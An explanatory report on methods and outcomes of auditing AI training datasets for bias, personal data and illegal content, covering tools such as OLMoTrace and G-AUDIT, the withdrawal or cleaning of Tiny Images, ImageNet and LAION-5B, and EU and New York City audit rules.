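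They also found that about half of LAION-2B-en's captions were duplicates, with "Front Cover" appearing just over a million times. Auditors have to decide whether to count a repeated caption every time, which better reflects what a model is trained on, or only once, which better reflects how many different things people wrote.

Newer tools need far fewer resources to search a large dataset. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. The index is less than half the size of the text and can count a short phrase in under half a second. The team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, which a large company or a well-funded regulator could easily afford.

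### Tracing a model's answer to its training text

Auditors can also start from a model's answer and look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo family of language models. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and publishes their training data, which for the largest model consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

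OLMoTrace first finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a passage is like looking up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace then keeps the most distinctive passages, generally long ones with unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Finally, it ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the question and answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

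If a model repeats a slur or a false claim about an ethnic group, a developer could use OLMoTrace to find training documents with the same words. Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence without it, or learned the idea from thousands of other pages.

The system also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code whose variables the researchers had renamed. The system did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. Stereotypes are probably even harder to trace. If a model calls a nurse "she", the matching words will be in millions of ordinary documents, and no single one of them is the source.

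### Can a language model run the audit?

People usually decide what an audit should look for, so they may miss problems they didn't expect. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), a language model looked for problems in 26.5 million Slovak web documents, with instructions that named no particular problem. It could run queries on all the documents and read up to 300 of them. For each problem it found, it wrote a rule that selects the affected documents.

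Three runs, costing less than $3 each, produced seven distinct findings. The largest was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.3% of the dataset and had passed all its filters. A native speaker labelled documents from each finding, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. In six of the findings, between 53% and 100% of the labelled documents were defective, compared with a baseline of 8% among the random ones. In the seventh, only one of 14 was defective, so the model's finding was a false alarm.

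The researchers also tried a simpler method, giving the same model 300 documents that the language detector had been unsure about, with no ability to explore further. It found four problems that the human labels confirmed, more than any of the three exploring runs, at less than half the cost. The exploring model provided exact counts and explanations that the simpler method lacked, and its rules can be rerun on the whole dataset in under a second.

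This audit looked for spam and text in the wrong language rather than social bias. Šuppa and colleagues measured only how often the selected documents were defective, so they don't know how many defects the model missed.

### What audits can miss

The labelling tools can themselves be biased. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on hate-speech datasets were much more likely to label tweets in African American English as abusive. Suppose 2% of the text from each of two communities is hateful, and a classifier detects 80% of it. If the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of the first community's harmless text and 3% of the second's, it will flag 2.6% of all the first community's text and 4.5% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the same average error rates would leave a gap, so auditors need to measure the classifier's errors separately for each community.

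Auditors also find mostly what they have defined in advance. WIMBD's search for personal information covers email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, because these have standard formats. Its phone pattern matches groups of three, three and four digits, as in North America, so it would miss many numbers from elsewhere. The count for another country could therefore be low even if the dataset contains many of its phone numbers.

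Datasets published as lists of links shrink as pictures disappear. Two years after CommonPool's creation, Hong and colleagues found that 21.4% of the links in their sample failed. The losses weren't quite random. Links whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, while those whose captions mentioned résumés failed less often. An audit of the surviving pictures therefore covers a somewhat different dataset from the one used to train earlier models. The dataset's makers could prevent this by keeping a copy for auditors, but they would then have to store any private or illegal pictures in it.

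Searching for bad items also can't reveal a skew among items that are harmless individually, such as a shortage of pictures of male nurses. To detect this kind of skew, auditors need labels for the people in the pictures, like those Girrbach and colleagues made for LAION-400M, and they still have to choose which associations to count.

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a dataset they can't obtain. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation for 41 language model releases. Of the 27 whose developers had released the model but not the means to reproduce it, only two disclosed the mix of languages in enough detail to meet the study's standard, and none disclosed the mix of subject areas. For most commercial models, outsiders can test only the outputs, which can reveal a bias but not where it came from.

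## What has changed after dataset audits?

Audits led the makers of three well-known image datasets to withdraw one permanently, delete most of the categories of people from another, and take the third offline for eight months to clean it. These changes removed offensive or illegal material but did little about stereotypes. They also could not fix or remove every copy of the data, or change models that developers had already trained. Governments have since begun to require routine audits. The best-studied law, in New York City, has led to few published audits, and there is no clear evidence that it has made hiring fairer.

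### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University introduced the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2006. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they took more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to download pictures for each noun from search engines. The nouns included slurs, which became labels for pictures of people.

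Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020) drew attention to offensive material in MIT's 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. The dataset had nearly 2,000 pictures labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, as well as labels such as "child molester" and photographs taken up women's skirts. The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT removed the dataset, by then 14 years old, in the same week that The Register, a technology news site, alerted the university.

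The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the whole dataset, although they could easily have deleted only the pictures labelled with slurs. Offensive pictures could also have harmless labels, and at 32 by 32 pixels people often couldn't tell what a picture showed. At five seconds per picture, one person would have needed about 55 working years to check all 79.3 million, and the makers doubted that even this would find every offensive picture. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that a small number of bad items had cancelled out the advantage of the dataset's size.

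The makers of Tiny Images asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but they had no way to enforce this. The request did not cover models already trained on the dataset. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study that found researchers had used three datasets, including Tiny Images, hundreds of times months after they were withdrawn. Some of the Tiny Images pictures also remain in CIFAR-10, a popular test dataset with separately made labels.

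### Fewer kinds of people in ImageNet

ImageNet's team reviewed its categories about a decade after creating the dataset. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), the team concluded that at most 158 of the 2,832 categories of people should stay. Some of the others were offensive, and some described things that a photograph can't show, such as whether someone is in debt. By removing whole categories, the team could repair ImageNet without checking every picture.

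The changes to ImageNet hardly affected the most widely used models. Most researchers train on a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), and all three passed the review. People also appear in pictures of pets, household objects and sports, but the team left those images for later work.

The team also measured the gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining categories and proposed ways to balance them. *Automating Ambiguity* discusses replacing pictures taken without consent with new ones of paid volunteers. But that might limit image datasets to organisations that can afford them, and the volunteers might be mostly poor, which would add a new skew.

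### The cleaning of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline and issued a public response on 19 December (LAION, 2023). It announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

LAION compared its data with lists from child protection organisations and Stanford. The lists included hashes, short codes calculated from known pictures or links, so LAION could find matches without anyone looking at the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had identified, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. LAION notes that many of these links probably no longer worked. Matching finds only material that somebody has already reported, so the dataset could still contain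 unreported abuse images.

The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million of the original pairs. Auditors would have needed to check nearly eight million random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Anyone with a copy of LAION-5B can use the new version's metadata to find and delete the links LAION removed, but LAION can't make them do it. Deleting links also doesn't change a model already trained on the images. Stanford recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

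Earlier evidence of stereotypes did not have the same effect. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported sexualised results for words such as "Latina" in LAION-400M, and LAION released the much larger LAION-5B the following year. Illegal pictures are easier to act on because the law requires their removal and child protection organisations have lists of them. No such list could identify which pictures to delete to stop a model from associating nurses with women.

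### Europe's duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to check their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists what a provider's procedures must address, including where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the provider assumes it measures.

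These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

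Examining data for bias can require sensitive information. To check whether loan records disadvantage a religious minority, a lender has to know or infer each borrower's religion, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on religion, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally included an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this exception as a conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law. The 2026 amendment widened the exception and put it in a new Article 4a.

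*Article 10 data and data governance* allows the use of sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for finding and correcting a bias, so a provider cannot use it if synthetic, anonymised or other data would do the job. The provider must protect the data, control and document who has access, and not share it with other parties. It must also delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

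Davenport points out in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the original exception was a permission rather than a duty. The European standards group that Davenport leads decided not to write a standard for it, partly because "strictly necessary" is hard to define. Without clear guidance, cautious companies may avoid collecting the data and so find it harder to detect bias.

Article 10 may also have little effect on web-scale datasets, because it applies to high-risk systems rather than to the general-purpose models on which companies often build those systems. A supplier of hiring software might carefully examine the résumés it used for fine-tuning, yet know about the language model's pretraining data only from the developer's public summary.

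### ETSI's 18 data-quality metrics

In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI published *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics*, which sets out 18 measures that companies could use to check their data. It includes measures of missing values, duplicates, delays, label quality, privacy and documentation, as well as two measures of bias. Measurement bias is the average difference between recorded values and true ones, and representation bias compares how often two groups have a favourable outcome.

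ETSI tried the measures on 20,631 readings from simulated jet engines and 32,561 records from the 1994 US census. The engine data scored well on most of the measures, as expected for simulated data. The table shows some of the census results.

| Measure | Result | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Share of entries that were not missing |
| Coverage | 100% | Whether all five census racial categories appeared |
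| Label quality | 100% | Whether 153 people with large capital gains had the high-income label |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Share of women earning over $50,000 (10.9%) divided by the share of men (30.6%) |
| Anonymity | Very high risk | Whether age, race, sex and country could single someone out |

Some of these scores are easy to misread. Coverage would still be 100% if the dataset included only one Black person, and the label check covered fewer than 0.5% of the records. The representation bias score does not measure how well the data represents any group. Women make up only a third of the records, but the score would be the same if they made up half and 10.9% of them still had high incomes. A score of 0.36 may also accurately reflect unequal incomes in 1994.

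A company could therefore publish the 100% for coverage and leave out the 0.36. ETSI expects data owners to check and report on their own datasets, and describes the document as groundwork for a later technical specification. ETSI also acknowledges that many of the measures need information from outside the dataset, such as tax records to confirm people's incomes. Captions in image-text datasets also usually have no favourable outcome to compare.

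### Finding shortcuts in medical data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for attributes a medical model could use as shortcuts. ICT&health reported in July 2026, in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, that the results had been published.

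A shortcut has to satisfy two conditions. The attribute must help to predict the answer, which the team calls utility, and a model must be able to detect it in the input, which they call detectability. Utility is based on

$$MI(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

where $A$ is the attribute, $Y$ is the correct answer and $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of patients at one and 20% at the other have a disease. Before you know the hospital, the diagnosis is a coin toss, which counts as 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the attribute provides 0.28 bits. If half the patients at each hospital had the disease, it would provide none. The team also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.

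To measure detectability, the team trains a model to predict the hospital from a scan and tests it on scans not used in training. If the disease is visible, the model could predict the hospital from whether the patient is ill, so the team trains separate models on ill and healthy patients.

Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on a dataset of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, which developers use to train models to recognise cancer.

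| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The greatest risks came from the year and the image size, which can indicate the camera or clinic. The model could detect the original size even after the team had resized every picture to the same dimensions. An audit that looked only at patients' age, sex and skin colour would have missed this. The zero for skin colour doesn't show that a model would work equally well for everyone. A dataset can have too few pictures of dark skin even if it contains no link between skin colour and cancer.

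The team also estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do. They gave the pictures an artificial mark about as informative as the real attributes, then reversed its link with cancer in the test pictures. In this deliberately bad case, the AUC fell by about 0.2. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random cancerous lesion higher than a random harmless one.

In a second test, the team examined 5,201 passages from medical records for possible stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But in these records all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore still treat patients differently by race or sex.

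G-AUDIT suggests which attributes to investigate, but experts still have to decide whether each one is a shortcut or a legitimate medical clue. It also needs a specific task and a record of each attribute, which web-scale datasets rarely have. FDA staff helped write the study, but that does not make the tool an FDA requirement.

### New York City audits outcomes instead

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring and promotion software since July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use a covered tool until an independent auditor has audited it for bias and they have given the required notices. They must have the audit repeated each year and post a summary online.

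The audit concerns the tool's decisions rather than its training data, so it can't show where a gap came from. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination, the auditor calculates

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach any particular ratio, including 0.8, the threshold that US federal agencies generally use.

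*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audit reports and only 13 had published notices for applicants. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

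Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all the audits it examined reported ratios above 0.8. The two studies used different collections of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues counted an audit if even one of its many ratios was low.

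Missing data makes the ratios less reliable, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If $n$ members of a group applied, $s$ were selected and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose another 100 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would fall to 20% and their ratio to 0.4. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.4. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could.

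The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers or use test data when there is too little real data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which don't measure how a tool treats real applicants.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement system "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

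### Do audits change practice?

The image datasets changed after outsiders published evidence of specific offensive or illegal items, or after the makers reviewed their own categories. In New York, an employer can comply with the law by publishing a low ratio and can keep using the same tool, so the law may mostly change documentation.

An audit could have effects that outsiders can't see, since an employer might drop a tool after a bad result and publish nothing. To measure any improvement, researchers would have to compare the same tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a different ratio reflected a change in the tool. Some employers had also replaced the old audit with the new one, so the researchers recommend a central public archive and standard formats.

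### Do public audits discourage open data?

Outsiders could examine Tiny Images and LAION-5B because their creators had released them. OpenAI never published the training data for CLIP, so nobody could search it in the same way or demand its withdrawal. A company that compares these cases might reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep its training data secret.

Employers in New York have a similar incentive. *Null Compliance* calculates that the maximum fine for not publishing an audit is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. Some employers may therefore prefer not to measure their tools' bias.

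Nobody has measured how much audits discourage companies from opening their data. Companies already had other reasons for secrecy, including copyright claims and competition. LAION has continued to publish very large datasets, including a video collection of 13 million hours listed in its *News & releases*. But LAION is a nonprofit committed to open data, so its choices are weak evidence of what a company would do.

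People who study these datasets also disagree about whether they should be public. Thiel, a Stanford researcher quoted by PetaPixel, said nobody should have released a scrape of the whole internet as open source without much more careful checks. *Automating Ambiguity* argues for open datasets because outsiders can audit only what they can access. Giving approved auditors confidential access would avoid spreading harmful material further, but the public would have to trust the auditors' findings.
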